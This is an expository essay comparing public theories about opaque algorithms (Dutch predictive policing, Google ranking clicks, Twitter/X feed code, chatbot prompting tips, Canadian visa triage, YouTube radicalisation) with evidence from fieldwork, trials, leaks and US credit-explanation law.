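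The intelligence officers used these results and their own reading of the reports to decide what to recommend, and CAS became something to check afterwards. Wendy described seeing a problem first, then looking at CAS and finding that "it supports our judgment". Such a check can add support only if the officers would change their advice when the model disagreed, and by then they believed they had good reasons to dismiss a prediction that didn't fit.

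The managers received a single slide with brief advice and no source. One slide recommended testing drivers for alcohol and drugs on weekend nights at certain locations, because of disorderly behaviour. Rick wanted to keep the choice of tools away from the managers, who in his view only needed a clear recommendation. The managers hadn't asked, and they tended to look at their phones during the presentations. Afterwards, they usually followed the slide's advice.

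All this may have improved the policing. The intelligence officers knew the area's crime reports well and had found plausible faults in the model, and human oversight is meant to let people override bad predictions. Nobody compared their advice with the model's, so there is no way to tell. But the managers became less able to judge either one. They wrote in an email that they were sending a specialised team to an area "based on the home and car burglary predictions", when the intelligence officers were basing their recommendations on their own figures. If the team had found nothing, the managers would have blamed the wrong source. The data scientists who maintained the model believed that the intelligence officers were making its predictions meaningful to the police, so they did not learn that its main readers had given up on it.

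### What the police came to believe

*Hotspots and blind spots*, which Waardenburg and colleagues wrote 23 months into the fieldwork, concentrates on the police officers who received the advice. These officers became more convinced that data and algorithms were objective, while the advice depended increasingly on the intelligence officers' judgement. One police officer, Michael, had heard how many variables CAS used and concluded that the machine "must really be a monster!" Harry thought a local police officer might have a personal agenda, whereas the data might point to a different crime in another part of town.

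Police officers responsible for particular neighbourhoods used to write the to-do lists for work in their areas. Once CAS arrived, their lists began to look haphazard, and management took over the job, with the intelligence officers as its main source. To a large extent, this replaced the local officers' personal views with those of office staff, though the police thought they were replacing them with data.

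Before a briefing in June 2018, CAS predicted a high level of nuisance, and Louisa searched the databases for a suspect and added him to the slide by hand. At the briefing, several police officers protested that he was a much tougher character and that it was ridiculous to watch him for mere nuisance. The commander ended the discussion by replying that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would "surely be a reasonable link". The officers had spotted a questionable decision by a colleague, but the slide did not distinguish Louisa's addition from the model's prediction.

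But the commander appealed to the department and did not mention the algorithm. Other police officers also mixed trust in the machine with trust in the people who understood it. The evidence that their belief in objectivity grew comes from observation and a few interviews, because the researchers did not measure anyone's confidence before CAS arrived. The evidence that the police accepted the advice without asking for reasons is stronger, since the observer watched it happen in meeting after meeting.

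### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of the certainty trough fits the police officers well. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie 1998) describes how doubt about a technology varies with people's distance from it. Its makers have doubts because they know its weaknesses. People at a middle distance, who rely on it or promote it without having made it, have the fewest doubts, and this dip in uncertainty is the trough. Doubt rises again among people who feel alienated from the technology. MacKenzie considers it too simple to expect that the people closest to a technology will have the most confidence in it and that ignorant people will fear it.

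Police officers and managers, at a middle distance from the model, were sure of it. The intelligence officers became less sure as they moved closer to it, as the theory would predict. But the data scientists, who were closest, defended its predictions about parking areas and morning burglaries with great confidence. They may have had doubts that they didn't share with outsiders. Another possibility is that "distance" covers several things. The data scientists were close to the mathematics but far from the burglary reports, and knowing how the model worked would not have told them what a time on a police form means. Both of the faults that the intelligence officers thought they had found concerned how well the data matched what happened on the streets.

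The trough describes people who are sincerely overconfident, whereas staff at the streaming agencies hid their doubts. The intelligence officers fall somewhere between the two. They seem to have believed their advice, and they gained status from it but no money. Wendy said that the department now had "a seat at the table." The officers concealed where the advice came from, partly because the managers kept asking for less information.

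This difference affects the remedy. Someone who is sincerely overconfident may respond to evidence of a model's errors, but the same evidence would do little for the streaming agencies, which are already aware of the gaps in their knowledge. In the Dutch case, the managers mostly lacked a label on each piece of advice showing whether it came from the model, the intelligence officer, or the model with the officer's additions. The office could also have recorded the predictions it deleted and later checked how many of the predicted crimes occurred. Patrols would have complicated the comparison, since they went to the places that stayed on the list, but managers would have had some evidence of whether the editing helped.

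Waardenburg's own recommendations are broader. Developers and users should work together from the start and learn something about each other's work. Organisations should also set limits on intermediaries and monitor them, so that they translate the model's output and don't replace it with their own judgment.

### How far one police station generalises

The main evidence comes from one intelligence department of about 15 people in one large Dutch city. Waardenburg observed the department for 565 hours, and the team conducted 33 formal interviews and collected several hundred documents. The article, the thesis and the earlier paper all draw on this fieldwork, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

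Waardenburg also went to 14 regional and national meetings of intelligence officers from other stations. Towards the end of the fieldwork, officers at these meetings collectively stressed the need to replace the predictions. This suggests that the practice was not limited to one office, although it doesn't show whether managers elsewhere were equally unaware of it.

Waardenburg's long access let her see things that the managers couldn't, but it may have skewed her account. She sat with the intelligence officers, helped with their searches and trained new recruits on CAS. She attended only two of their meetings with the data scientists, who come across as rather stubborn. She did interview seven of the data scientists, which should have corrected some of the imbalance.

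A study like this can show that a sequence of events is possible and how each step led to the next, but not how often the sequence occurs, which depends on conditions that vary a good deal between workplaces. The Dutch police is hierarchical and keeps its departments separate, and its managers valued short instructions. Waardenburg suggests that radiologists, for example, might want as much evidence as possible before making a decision, and an intermediary who gave them one slide without a source would probably not persuade them.

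Waardenburg also expects the consequences to grow with more advanced models, because CAS was fairly simple and later models are harder to understand. That could well be right, but the Dutch case is weak evidence for it. CAS could have been explained to the intelligence officers, but they never received those explanations, so their experience cannot show what happens when even the developers cannot explain a model.

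## Leaks, court testimony and published code compared with the stories

Search consultants argued for years about whether Google ranks pages partly by how many people click on them, and nobody outside the company could settle the question. In 2023 Google's search engineers testified under oath in the US government's antitrust case against the company, and in 2024 a large set of its internal documents leaked. Twitter published part of its feed's code in 2023. This evidence makes it possible to check some of the experts' stories and what the companies told the public.

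### What Google's spokespeople said about clicks

The consultants theorized that if searchers keep skipping the first result and clicking on the third, Google will move the third one up. Rand Fishkin, who co-founded the search consultancy that became Moz, ran experiments on this from 2013 to 2015. He also theorized that Google distinguished long clicks, where the searcher stays on the page, from short ones, where they come straight back.

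Search Engine Land's *Former Googler* collects what Google's Gary Illyes, who often answered the trade's questions, said about clicks. In 2015 he told an audience that Google mainly used them to evaluate its systems and run experiments. He thought using them directly in ranking made little sense because so many people were trying to distort them. When the interviewer pressed him, he said Google did use clicks to personalise results. For example, someone who searches for "apple" and clicks on the company will see more of the company next time.

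Illyes gave his bluntest answer in February 2019, in a question session on Reddit. A user asked whether RankBrain, a machine-learning part of Google's ranking, looked at how people behave. Marie Haynes' *February 8 2019 Gary Illyes Reddit AMA* (2019) records his reply that RankBrain used past search data to predict what a user would most likely click on. In the same answer he dismissed three things as "generally made up crap": dwell time (how long a visitor stays on a page), click-through rate (the share of people shown a result who click on it) and whatever Fishkin's latest theory was.

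The first half of that answer nearly confirms what the second half mocks, but the trade press treated it as a denial. Search Engine Land's *How Google will shift resources to media search* reported that Illyes had said once again that Google didn't use such signals. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2019) called him a "straight shooter" who wouldn't say it unless he believed it. Illyes may be sincere, but his sincerity isn't evidence of how Google ranks pages.

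Twelve weeks earlier, the Google engineer Eric Lehman had prepared a slide headed "sensitive topics". In it he asked colleagues not to discuss the use of clicks in search except with people who needed to know. "Google has a public position. It is debatable," he wrote, and asked them not to make up their own position. The list of trial exhibits in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2023) dates the presentation to 16 November 2018. Nothing suggests that Illyes had seen the presentation.

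Lehman, who had worked at Google for 17 years, testified in September 2023 that the company acknowledged using clicks to evaluate its search systems. It tried not to confirm that it also used them in ranking, but did not outright deny it. He said Google didn't want to send a clear message to people who might manipulate the results with fake clicks. He added that pretty much everybody knew about the use in ranking anyway, so some colleagues questioned the secrecy.

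Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that regulators should not take claims about gaming at face value, because a company can use such claims to hide choices that serve only itself. Google's worry about fake clicks was reasonable, but if the manipulators already knew, as Lehman thought, the vagueness probably misled mainly the people who trusted Google's word.

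### What the engineers said under oath

Pandu Nayak, Google's vice-president for search, gave the fullest account of how Google uses clicks in his testimony of 18 October 2023 (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). Google keeps an index that lists the pages on which each word occurs. When someone types a query, the system compares the lists for its words and retrieves tens of thousands of matching pages. It then scores these pages with many signals, keeps the best few hundred, and uses machine-learning models to adjust their order.

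One of the scoring signals is Navboost, which dates from about 2005 or earlier. It records which results people clicked on for each past query. Google kept 18 months of these clicks until 2017, when it ran tests and cut the period to 13 months. Notes of a call with Nayak, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, describe Navboost as a measure of how often users click on a document for a given query, broken down by location and device type. Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits* reproduces a slide that lists user interactions as one of three "pillars of ranking", alongside the text of the page and what other web pages say about it.

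So the consultants were right that clicks affect rankings, and Fishkin seems to have been right about long and short clicks. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* quotes a trial document that defines Google's click signal as, historically, how long a user stayed on a page before going back to the results. This is almost exactly the dwell time that Illyes had dismissed.

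Search Engine Land's article about Lehman appeared a few weeks before Nayak's evidence, so it could not take that evidence into account. It concluded that Lehman's testimony did not mean clicks were a direct ranking factor. Its example of a direct factor was a site with 101 clicks automatically overtaking a site with 100. Hardly anyone believes in a rule that crude, and Google can use clicks in ranking without one. The writer acknowledged that he had no access to the algorithm and couldn't be certain.

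The government's lawyers also had simple stories. One of them, Kenneth Dintzer, suggested that Navboost cut the results from tens of thousands to two or three hundred. Nayak repeatedly corrected him, pointing out that many pages have no clicks and that Google also scores pages on how well they match the topic, which other pages link to them and where the searcher is. Google had a motive to play down the importance of its user data, since the government was trying to show that the data gave it an advantage over competitors. But the point about pages without clicks is hard to dispute, and a consultant who now tells clients that clicks decide everything has replaced one wrong theory with another.

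Another lawyer showed Lehman a slide from a 2018 staff meeting with three arrows circling the words "virtuous cycle". She read it as a loop in which happy users produce better data, which leads to better results and happier users. Lehman said the better data came from showing people a clearer preview of each page, because their clicks carry more information when they know what they are choosing. After some thought he admitted that he didn't understand why it was a cycle. He hadn't made the slide. It looks like the sort of loose story that a company's staff tell each other, but the lawyer was using it as evidence of how the system worked.

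Lehman also expected user data to matter less over time, because newer language models could learn much of the same thing from raw text. The testimony describes Google Search as it was in 2023 and earlier.

### The 2024 leak

In May 2024, search consultant Erfan Azimi showed Fishkin more than 2,500 pages of internal Google documentation. Fishkin published his account in SparkToro's *An Anonymous Source Shared Thousands of Leaked Google Search API Documents* (2024). The pages listed 14,014 attributes, or kinds of data Google's systems can store. They had been on the code-sharing site GitHub for about six weeks. Two former Google employees told Fishkin the pages looked genuine, and Google later confirmed the leak.

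The documentation includes fields for "good" and "bad" clicks and for the length of clicks, which fits the testimony. Fishkin also thought the leak contradicted denials by Google staff that the company considered a site's age, held back new sites in a "sandbox" or treated subdomains separately in ranking. Rappler pointed to Google's denial that it used data from its Chrome browser to rank pages. According to Fishkin, the documents suggest that Google calculates several measures from Chrome page views.

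A list of stored data can refute a company's claim that it doesn't collect something, but not its claim that it doesn't use that data in ranking. A system may store a number for testing, for fighting spam, or because nobody deleted the field. Fishkin wrote that the documentation doesn't show how much weight any element has or prove which ones the ranking uses. In a statement to Search Engine Roundtable, Google warned against "inaccurate assumptions" based on old or incomplete information, and it declined to discuss specifics. The warning was fair, but only Google could have supplied the missing information.

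The leak strengthened the case that clicks affect search rankings because sworn testimony already supported it. There is no such testimony about site age or Chrome data. Consultants who had always believed in these factors now have a document to quote, but whether the factors affect rankings is almost as uncertain as before.

### Twitter's code and what it left out

Elon Musk published parts of the code behind Twitter's "For You" feed on 31 March 2023. Critics told Robison (2023), in *Elon Musk's open-source Twitter code is 'completely dishonest' and akin to misinformation*, that the code lacked the data needed to understand it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan was more measured in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. He found that Twitter used the same kind of system as most large platforms, which predicts how each user will react to each post.

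The code contained the formula for combining these predictions. Models estimated how likely a user was to do various things, such as reply to a post or report it. The system multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results. *X just open-sourced its algorithm*, by helloai, gives a weight of +75 for a reply that the author then engages with and roughly −369 for a report. A 1% chance of such a reply adds 0.75 to a post's score, and a 0.2% chance of a report subtracts 0.74, so two expected reports per thousand viewers roughly cancel out ten such replies.

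Creators who believed that the feed rewarded conversation were broadly right, at least in 2023. But the weights are of limited use to a creator who doesn't know the probabilities, which came from models trained on users' past behaviour. Twitter published neither the models nor the data, and Narayanan accepts that it couldn't have.

The code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Narayanan points out that this doesn't multiply their audience by the same amount. Suppose a post needs a score of 10 to appear near the top of someone's feed. Quadrupling lifts a post from 3 to 12, so the user now sees it. A post that starts at 1 still falls short, and one that starts at 15 would have appeared anyway.

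Publishing the code also started new rumours, including one that Twitter pushed down posts about Ukraine. Messing found that this was wrong in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. He thought the published parts were authentic but "highly redacted". He also asked whether the release was a distraction from Twitter's decision to cut off data access that outside researchers had relied on. That access would have let them measure what the feed showed people, which is probably more useful to an overseer than the code.

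X, formerly Twitter, published new code in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), Musk promised a new release every four weeks, with notes explaining the changes. LexisNexis reported that the developers had removed every "hand-engineered" feature and most hand-written rules, leaving a large neural network to decide what was relevant based on each user's history. If so, the trained network now makes the decisions that outsiders most want to understand, and they can learn less from the code around it than they could from the 2023 code.

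John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that this release was also "redacted". He was troubled that it gave people the sense that they could use it for auditing or oversight, which he said was "not really possible at all". X released more code on 15 May. An anonymous analysis with the same title as helloai's, *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026), found only a small model in it, without the weights that X uses for its real feed. The analysis relied partly on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to read the code.

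LexisNexis also reported complaints from X users across the political spectrum that their reach had collapsed or that the new algorithm was censoring them. The published code is not enough to determine whether these complaints are justified. A feed has a limited number of places near the top, so any large change to the ranking will shrink some people's audiences and enlarge others', and those who gain seldom complain. One would expect complaints from every side if X had no political aim, but they don't rule out such an aim.

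### A suspicion that users could test

Twitter used to crop large photographs automatically, with a model that predicted which part people would look at first. In 2020 users began to suspect that the model favored white faces over black ones. They posted tall images with a white face at one end and a black face at the other, checked which face appeared in the preview, then swapped the faces and repeated the test. Twitter replied that it had tested the model for bias before launch and had found none.

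The company's researchers then tested the cropping again, and in May 2021 Twitter reported a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white people over black people and an 8% difference in favour of women over men. Twitter largely abandoned automatic cropping. That summer it ran a public competition to find further bias. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* describes the winning entry, which showed that the model favoured faces that were slim, young and light-skinned, with smooth skin and stereotypically feminine features.

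The users were right about the direction of the bias but probably not about its size, because a 4% bias would hardly show in any one picture and people share the pictures that look outrageous. Their theory was also incomplete, since race was only one of several things that affected the crop. It still worked as oversight because anyone could upload a picture, see the result within seconds and repeat the test with the faces reversed. The results were public, so the company had to re-examine the cropping.

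According to Platformer, Twitter supplied evidence for another old criticism, that its ranking favours some politics over others. The company compared its algorithmic timeline with a chronological one and found that the algorithm generally amplified politicians' posts more. It also amplified right-leaning news organisations more than left-leaning ones. These findings count against the belief of many conservatives that Twitter was burying them, though a study of ranking doesn't cover suspended accounts or deleted posts.

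### Tips and threats for chatbots

Chatbot users also share theories about how to get better answers, and two popular ones are offering the chatbot a tip and threatening it. Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had as much access to a system as anybody, endorsed the theory about threats in 2025.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the theories that tips and threats improve a model's answers in *Prompting Science Report 3*. They gave several models from Google and OpenAI difficult multiple-choice questions, including 198 in graduate-level science, and asked each question 25 times with each version of the prompt. Some prompts included a promise of a thousand or a trillion dollars, and others included a threat to punch the model or kick a puppy. Tips and threats generally made no significant difference to the average score.

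Results on single questions varied much more. Some prompts raised accuracy on a question by up to 36 points and others lowered it by up to 35, with no way to tell in advance which would happen. Chance probably explains much of this. If a model gets a question right half the time, two batches of 25 attempts with the same prompt will differ by 10 points or more about half the time. Across 198 such questions, a few would differ by 30 or more.

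This helps explain how the advice survives. Someone who promises a tip and gets a better answer will credit the tip and post about it. Unlike the live-streamers, chatbot users can repeat the experiment at almost no cost, but they would need to do so hundreds of times. The results come from models that are now well behind the best ones. They cover exam questions, so they don't rule out an effect on essays or long tasks.

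### Guessing at a visa decision

Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort visitor visa applications by complexity and to approve some applicants as eligible. Applicants can't run experiments on it. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the government's published documents about this system with what applicants wrote on Reddit. They collected 3,227 posts from five forums, but only about 5% fell into groups of discussions specifically about these visas.

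The applicants tried to work out hidden rules from each other's results. They discussed how much money to show in a bank account, whether owning property helped and whether a US visa would speed things up. One wrote that a friend who reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for a four-hour layover was refused a transit visa, partly for insufficient finances. "Is this not enough?" the applicant asked. Others gave advice, such as adding a letter from an employer or avoiding any hint of wanting to immigrate.

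The official documents are an impact assessment and a review by Canada's National Research Council. The assessment asked 65 questions about risk, only nine of which called for a long answer. The reviewers identified the model as a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests, and praised it for being transparent. When they suggested trying more complex models, the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. But the documents give little detail about which facts the tree tests, so applicants still have no explanation of how it sorts their cases.

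The documents show that an officer makes every refusal, contrary to what one might suspect. The system can only make positive decisions on eligibility. Officers don't see the rules that sorted an application or the results of the system's analysis, which should stop them from deferring to it as the Dutch police deferred to the intelligence department's slides. So most of the guesses about bank balances are guesses about how officers think.

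The guesses about waiting times may concern the algorithm more, since it affects who goes down the fast route, but applicants cannot test them. The forums attract people with problems, and even a correct guess could soon be out of date because the research council endorsed retraining the model every three months. Das and colleagues add that the forums give useful advice to people with common circumstances but little to those with unusual cases. They also warn that applicants who tailor their files to rumoured criteria give officers more to check and lengthen delays for later applicants.

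The officials' account also has a weakness. The impact assessment rates the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact" because decisions are reversible, but this leaves out the harm of a decision that comes too late. One applicant wanted her parents with her for the birth of a child in November and was afraid that another refusal would hurt their future chances.

### Blaming YouTube's algorithm

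The creators and applicants were trying to explain their own results. Journalists and academics also tell stories about algorithms, and the political scientist Kevin Munger thinks that one of theirs spread because it suited them. According to the story, YouTube's recommendations lead viewers down a "rabbit hole" of ever more extreme videos until they turn against mainstream institutions. In *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, Munger argues that this became the centre of research on YouTube's politics because it implies an obvious remedy. On this account, if Google accepted lower profits and changed the algorithm, the alternative media would shrink and the old gatekeepers would regain their position. That makes the story reassuring, even though the harm it describes is alarming.

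Munger's own explanation is supply and demand. YouTube made political video cheap to produce, and people who drive trucks or work with headphones on can listen for hours when they can't read. From about 2013 to 2017, he argues, far-right creators made many videos in a style that appealed to alienated young people, and the left made almost none. Any system that matched viewers to videos would have sent some viewers to far-right ones.

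Munger tests the story on Caleb, the young man at the centre of the *New York Times* podcast *Rabbit Hole*. Caleb began with a recommended video by a far-right YouTuber and watched many more, then changed his mind again after finding left-wing creators, also on YouTube. Munger thinks the algorithm would probably have had to be very different to keep Caleb away from a creator who was already popular.

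Munger also complains that critics who warn the public that these systems can control minds help the companies to advertise by repeating their sales pitch. When the podcast's presenter suggested that YouTube's staff "tinker" with the algorithm, the chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, interrupted to say that she hoped they did more than tinker. Facebook likewise wants advertisers to believe that its targeting is powerful.

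Munger's account of why the theory spread doesn't bear on whether it is true, since a theory can be both convenient and correct. He also has little evidence for his account, which is as untested as the researchers' theory of YouTube. He concedes that reviewers weren't convinced and that he struggled to show that the focus on the algorithm was as common as he thought. In *The YouTube Apparatus* (2024), he writes that comprehensive data on how academics choose such questions doesn't yet exist.

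A stronger reply on the substance is that changing the algorithm could help even if it would not have saved Caleb. If YouTube followed one extreme video with another slightly less often, that could matter to many viewers who were less keen than he was. The demand that Munger treats as already there also depends partly on the ranking. His book argues that creators adapt their videos to the views, likes and comments they receive, and the algorithm strongly affects who gets views. Twitter's comparison of two timelines shows that ranking can change the political mix people see on at least one platform. Critics may also sensibly focus on the algorithm because it is the part one company can change.

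This reply shows that YouTube's algorithm could have had a large effect, but we can't tell from the evidence here whether it did. Only YouTube could test this, by showing similar viewers different rankings for a year or two. Munger accepts that the answer may differ between platforms, and thinks the algorithm is central on TikTok.

### The tally, and how these systems came to light

The table sorts the main stories by how they have fared. "Untestable" means that outsiders can't test the story with what is now public.

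| Story | Who told it | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks affect Google's rankings | Search consultants | Nayak's testimony | Confirmed |
| Google considers how long visitors stay on a page | Fishkin | Trial document, for earlier years | Confirmed |
| Replies lift a post on Twitter | Creators | 2023 code | Confirmed for 2023 |
| Twitter's cropping favoured white faces | Users | Twitter's own tests | Confirmed, but the effect was small |
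| Theories about clicks are "made up" | Google's Illyes | Nayak's testimony | Refuted |
| Twitter pushed down posts about Ukraine | Readers of the code | Messing's reading of the code | Refuted |
| Tips and threats improve a chatbot's answers | Users, Brin | Meincke and colleagues | Refuted on average, for older models |
| Google ranks sites by age or Chrome data | Search consultants | The leak shows only stored data | Untestable |
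| X censors people like me | Users on all sides | X withheld the trained model | Untestable |
| A US visa speeds up a Canadian one | Applicants | Documents omit the criteria | Untestable |
| YouTube's algorithm radicalises viewers | Journalists, academics | Disputed | Untestable |

The outsiders do fairly well in the table, but it doesn't give their success rate. Most of the stories are there because someone had a reason to open up the system, and that reason often had to do with the answer. The government's lawyers asked about clicks because user data mattered to their case and because a slide headed "sensitive topics" was useful to them. They had no reason to spend court time on the many theories that consultants got wrong. Azimi gave Fishkin the documents hoping he would refute "lies" that Google's staff had spread, and people rarely leak documents that show a spokesperson telling the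 truth.

Companies that publish voluntarily choose what to include, and X left out the part that would have exposed it most. Users find visible faults, like a badly cropped face. They would have had much more trouble finding a credit score that was slightly too low for one group, because applicants don't see each other's scores.

Leaks and lawsuits tend to expose cases where a company misled people, so they make official stories look worse than they are on average. Secrecy may have the opposite effect. If Cofone and Strandburg are right that companies use gaming and trade secrets as excuses when they have something to hide, some of the worst systems are among those that nobody outside the company has seen. The public knows about Amazon's CV-screening tool, which put women at a disadvantage, because Reuters reported on it in 2018. Similar tools may exist that no journalist has heard about.

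Cofone and Strandburg propose a way to choose which systems to open that relies less on luck. Regulators could routinely collect error rates, and how they differ between groups, because this information would be of little help to anyone trying to cheat or copy a system. They could then demand fuller disclosure wherever the errors fell heavily on one group or mostly in one direction, whether or not anyone had leaked a document or filed a lawsuit.

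## Legal and legislative records on credit scores

American lenders must give reasons when they refuse someone credit, whereas Google does not have to explain its rankings. These reasons are short causal accounts of an opaque system, like the explanations that search consultants sell, but lenders have a legal duty to make them accurate. Laws, court judgments and legislative debates about credit scores therefore show what happens to such accounts when someone has the power to insist on accuracy.

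### How a points score works

According to *Credit Scoring in the United States* (Kiviat, 2019), the Chicago mail-order company Spiegel and some banks and finance companies began scoring credit applicants in the 1930s. They gave points for occupation, marital status, race, income and neighbourhood, with more for home owners than renters and more for professionals than labourers. Anyone whose total passed a threshold got credit. The companies chose these characteristics partly because they saw them as signs of moral fibre.

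In 1941 doctoral student David Durand used statistics to work out which borrower traits best separated good loans from bad ones. The lending industry mostly ignored his results. When Fair Isaac, the company behind today's FICO scores, offered its scoring to 50 lenders in the late 1950s, only one accepted.

A statistical scorecard lists a few factors, divides each into bands and assigns points to each band based on how past borrowers in that band repaid. Someone who uses little of their available credit might get 60 points for that factor, and someone close to the limit might get 20. The lender only adds up the points and compares the total with a pass mark, so anyone with the card can see exactly what each factor contributed.

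A scorecard that anyone can follow can still be unfair. Lenders were using race in the early 1970s. Kiviat cites a scorecard that gave seven points for being white, four for being Hispanic and none for being black, so the discrimination was at least obvious to anyone who saw the card.

After Congress banned the use of race and sex in lending, federal officials presented scoring as a way to make decisions without human prejudice. Lenders adopted it partly to deflect accusations of discrimination. This reassuring theory was only partly right, because a scoring system that gives two people with identical records the same score can still give one racial group lower scores through a factor correlated with race, such as neighbourhood.

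### What a refused applicant learns

The ban is part of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the detailed rules are in Regulation B. Lenders must tell a refused applicant the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. Under section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B, they can't say only that the applicant fell short of their internal standards or "failed to achieve a qualifying score". A sample form lists 23 common reasons and leaves one open for the lender to fill in, according to JD Supra's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials*. Lenders call short standard statements like these reason codes.

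The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, lenders may name only factors they actually scored and may not omit any that was a principal reason for the decision. They do not have to give a set number of reasons, though more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. They also do not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so they can list "length of residence" without saying it was too short.

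Lenders have to name the true factor even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. The drafters prioritized faithful explanations, which match what the system computes, over merely plausible ones. An applicant who reads "age of automobile" may well think the lender is being absurd, and is then better able to complain than someone given a sensible but false reason.

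Some lenders combine a credit score with an employee's judgement. When they refuse an applicant, the reasons they give must come from the stage the applicant failed. If a middling score sent the file to an employee who then refused it, the reasons must come from both stages. The Dutch police managers had no such rule, and could not tell the model's advice from the intelligence officers' own.

If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles a refused applicant to see the score and a list of up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if recent inquiries are one of them. This list does not count as the reasons for the refusal. The two can properly differ, because the score may be only one of the things the lender considered.

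### Two correct reasons for one refusal

Even with a simple scorecard, the main reason for refusing a loan isn't obvious. Suppose a lender scores three factors and sets the pass mark at 120. An applicant gets 20 points for credit use, 40 for length of credit history and 30 for recent applications, a total of 90. The lender refuses the loan and has to say why.

It could compare the applicant with everyone who applies, or with the people who only just got through.

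| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 20 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Length of history | 40 | 50 | 10 | 58 | 18 |
| Recent applications | 30 | 35 | 5 | 34 | 4 |
| Total | 90 | 145 | 55 | 122 | 32 |

The main reason for the rejection is credit use if the applicant is compared with all applicants, but length of credit history if the comparison is with those just above the pass mark. This is because people who barely pass also tend to score poorly on credit use and make up for it with a long history.

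The CFPB's commentary accepts either of these baselines, as well as any other method that gives results substantially similar to one of them. Here the two approved methods give different results, so a lender could correctly put either "length of credit history" or "credit use" at the top of its letter.

A lender that uses only three factors could list them all, and the choice of baseline would affect only their order. When a lender uses ten or fifteen factors but has room to list only four, the baseline can determine which ones the applicant learns about.

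Applicants will probably read the main reason as advice, which neither method was designed to give. Someone told about their history might wait until it earned the 58 points that people just above the pass mark get, and would then be refused again with 108 points. Someone who raised their points for credit use to the overall average of 60 would have 130 and pass. With other numbers, the first person could easily pass and the second be refused.

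In the scoring system described here, every number is known and the score is a sum. Even so, a truthful lender gives the applicant only one of several true explanations.

### When the factors interact

In a points-based score, 20 points for credit use count the same whatever else is in the file. A machine-learned model can treat heavy credit use as harmless in someone with a long history and as a bad sign in a new borrower. This may well improve its predictions, but it makes "the main reason" much harder to identify.

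A hypothetical model gives a typical applicant 100 points and has a pass mark of 85. Neither heavy credit use nor a short credit history lowers the score by itself, but together they lower it by 30 points. Making many recent applications always lowers it by 12. An applicant with all three problems scores 58.

One way to find the main reason for a low score is to start from the typical applicant and add the real applicant's problems one at a time. Adding either the credit use or the short history alone leaves the score unchanged, while adding the recent applications lowers it by 12 points, so recent applications are the main reason. Another way is to start from the real applicant and remove the problems one at a time. Improving credit use or lengthening the history raises the score by 30 points, while having fewer applications raises it by 12, so recent applications rank last.

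A popular compromise is the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. The analyst adds the problems in every possible order and averages the points lost to each one. This attributes 15 points each to credit use and history and 12 to recent applications. The numbers conveniently add up to the 42 points the applicant lost, but they make the three causes look about equally important. Three factors can be added in six orders, but 20 can be added in more than two quintillion, so software usually estimates the answer.

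The choice matters because an applicant who is told "recent applications" and stops applying elsewhere will score 70 and fail again. Fixing either of the other problems would bring the score to 88.

To use either baseline in the commentary, a lender needs a separate score for each factor to compare with an average. Credit use has no separate score in this model. A lender may use another method if it gives similar results, but it is unclear what the results should be similar to.

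Lenders can still explain such a model by changing one thing at a time in the applicant's file and truthfully reporting how the result changes. But they have to choose a method, and a lender who tried several could pick the one that gave the least embarrassing answer. An examiner who read only the letters to applicants would see nothing wrong.

### Guidance that the US bureau withdrew

The bureau had issued two circulars on complex models. The first, from June 2022, covered lenders' duty to give reasons when they rely on complex algorithms. The second, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), told lenders they could not rely on the sample form's checklist if its reasons did not accurately identify why they had refused someone. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes a further warning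 against reasons so broad or vague that they "obscure the specific and accurate reasons relied upon".

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, among 67 documents withdrawn at once (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). According to the National Consumer Law Center's legal reference work *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the bureau did so because its policy is now generally not to issue guidance, and it did not dispute the documents' content. It promised to review whether to reinstate some of them. The law firm Krieg DeVault reports a stricter test, under which even lawful guidance should return only if reinstating it is necessary and would reduce the burden of compliance.

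The withdrawal did not change Regulation B or its commentary, so lenders who use machine learning must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons. It did remove an official statement that spelled out this requirement for complex models, and lenders probably worry less that the bureau will enforce it.

Regulation B is also in dispute. In October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the bureau for removing or narrowing three of the regulation's long-standing protections. The National Consumer Law Center, which is representing them, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

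Another federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks and recently published a framework for their use of AI. The campaign group Better Markets criticizes the framework for not addressing the risk that a model will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every such refusal and independent audits of lending models. The audits would probably do more for oversight, because an auditor can run thousands of files through a model and see who fares badly, while even a perfect explanation covers only one refusal.

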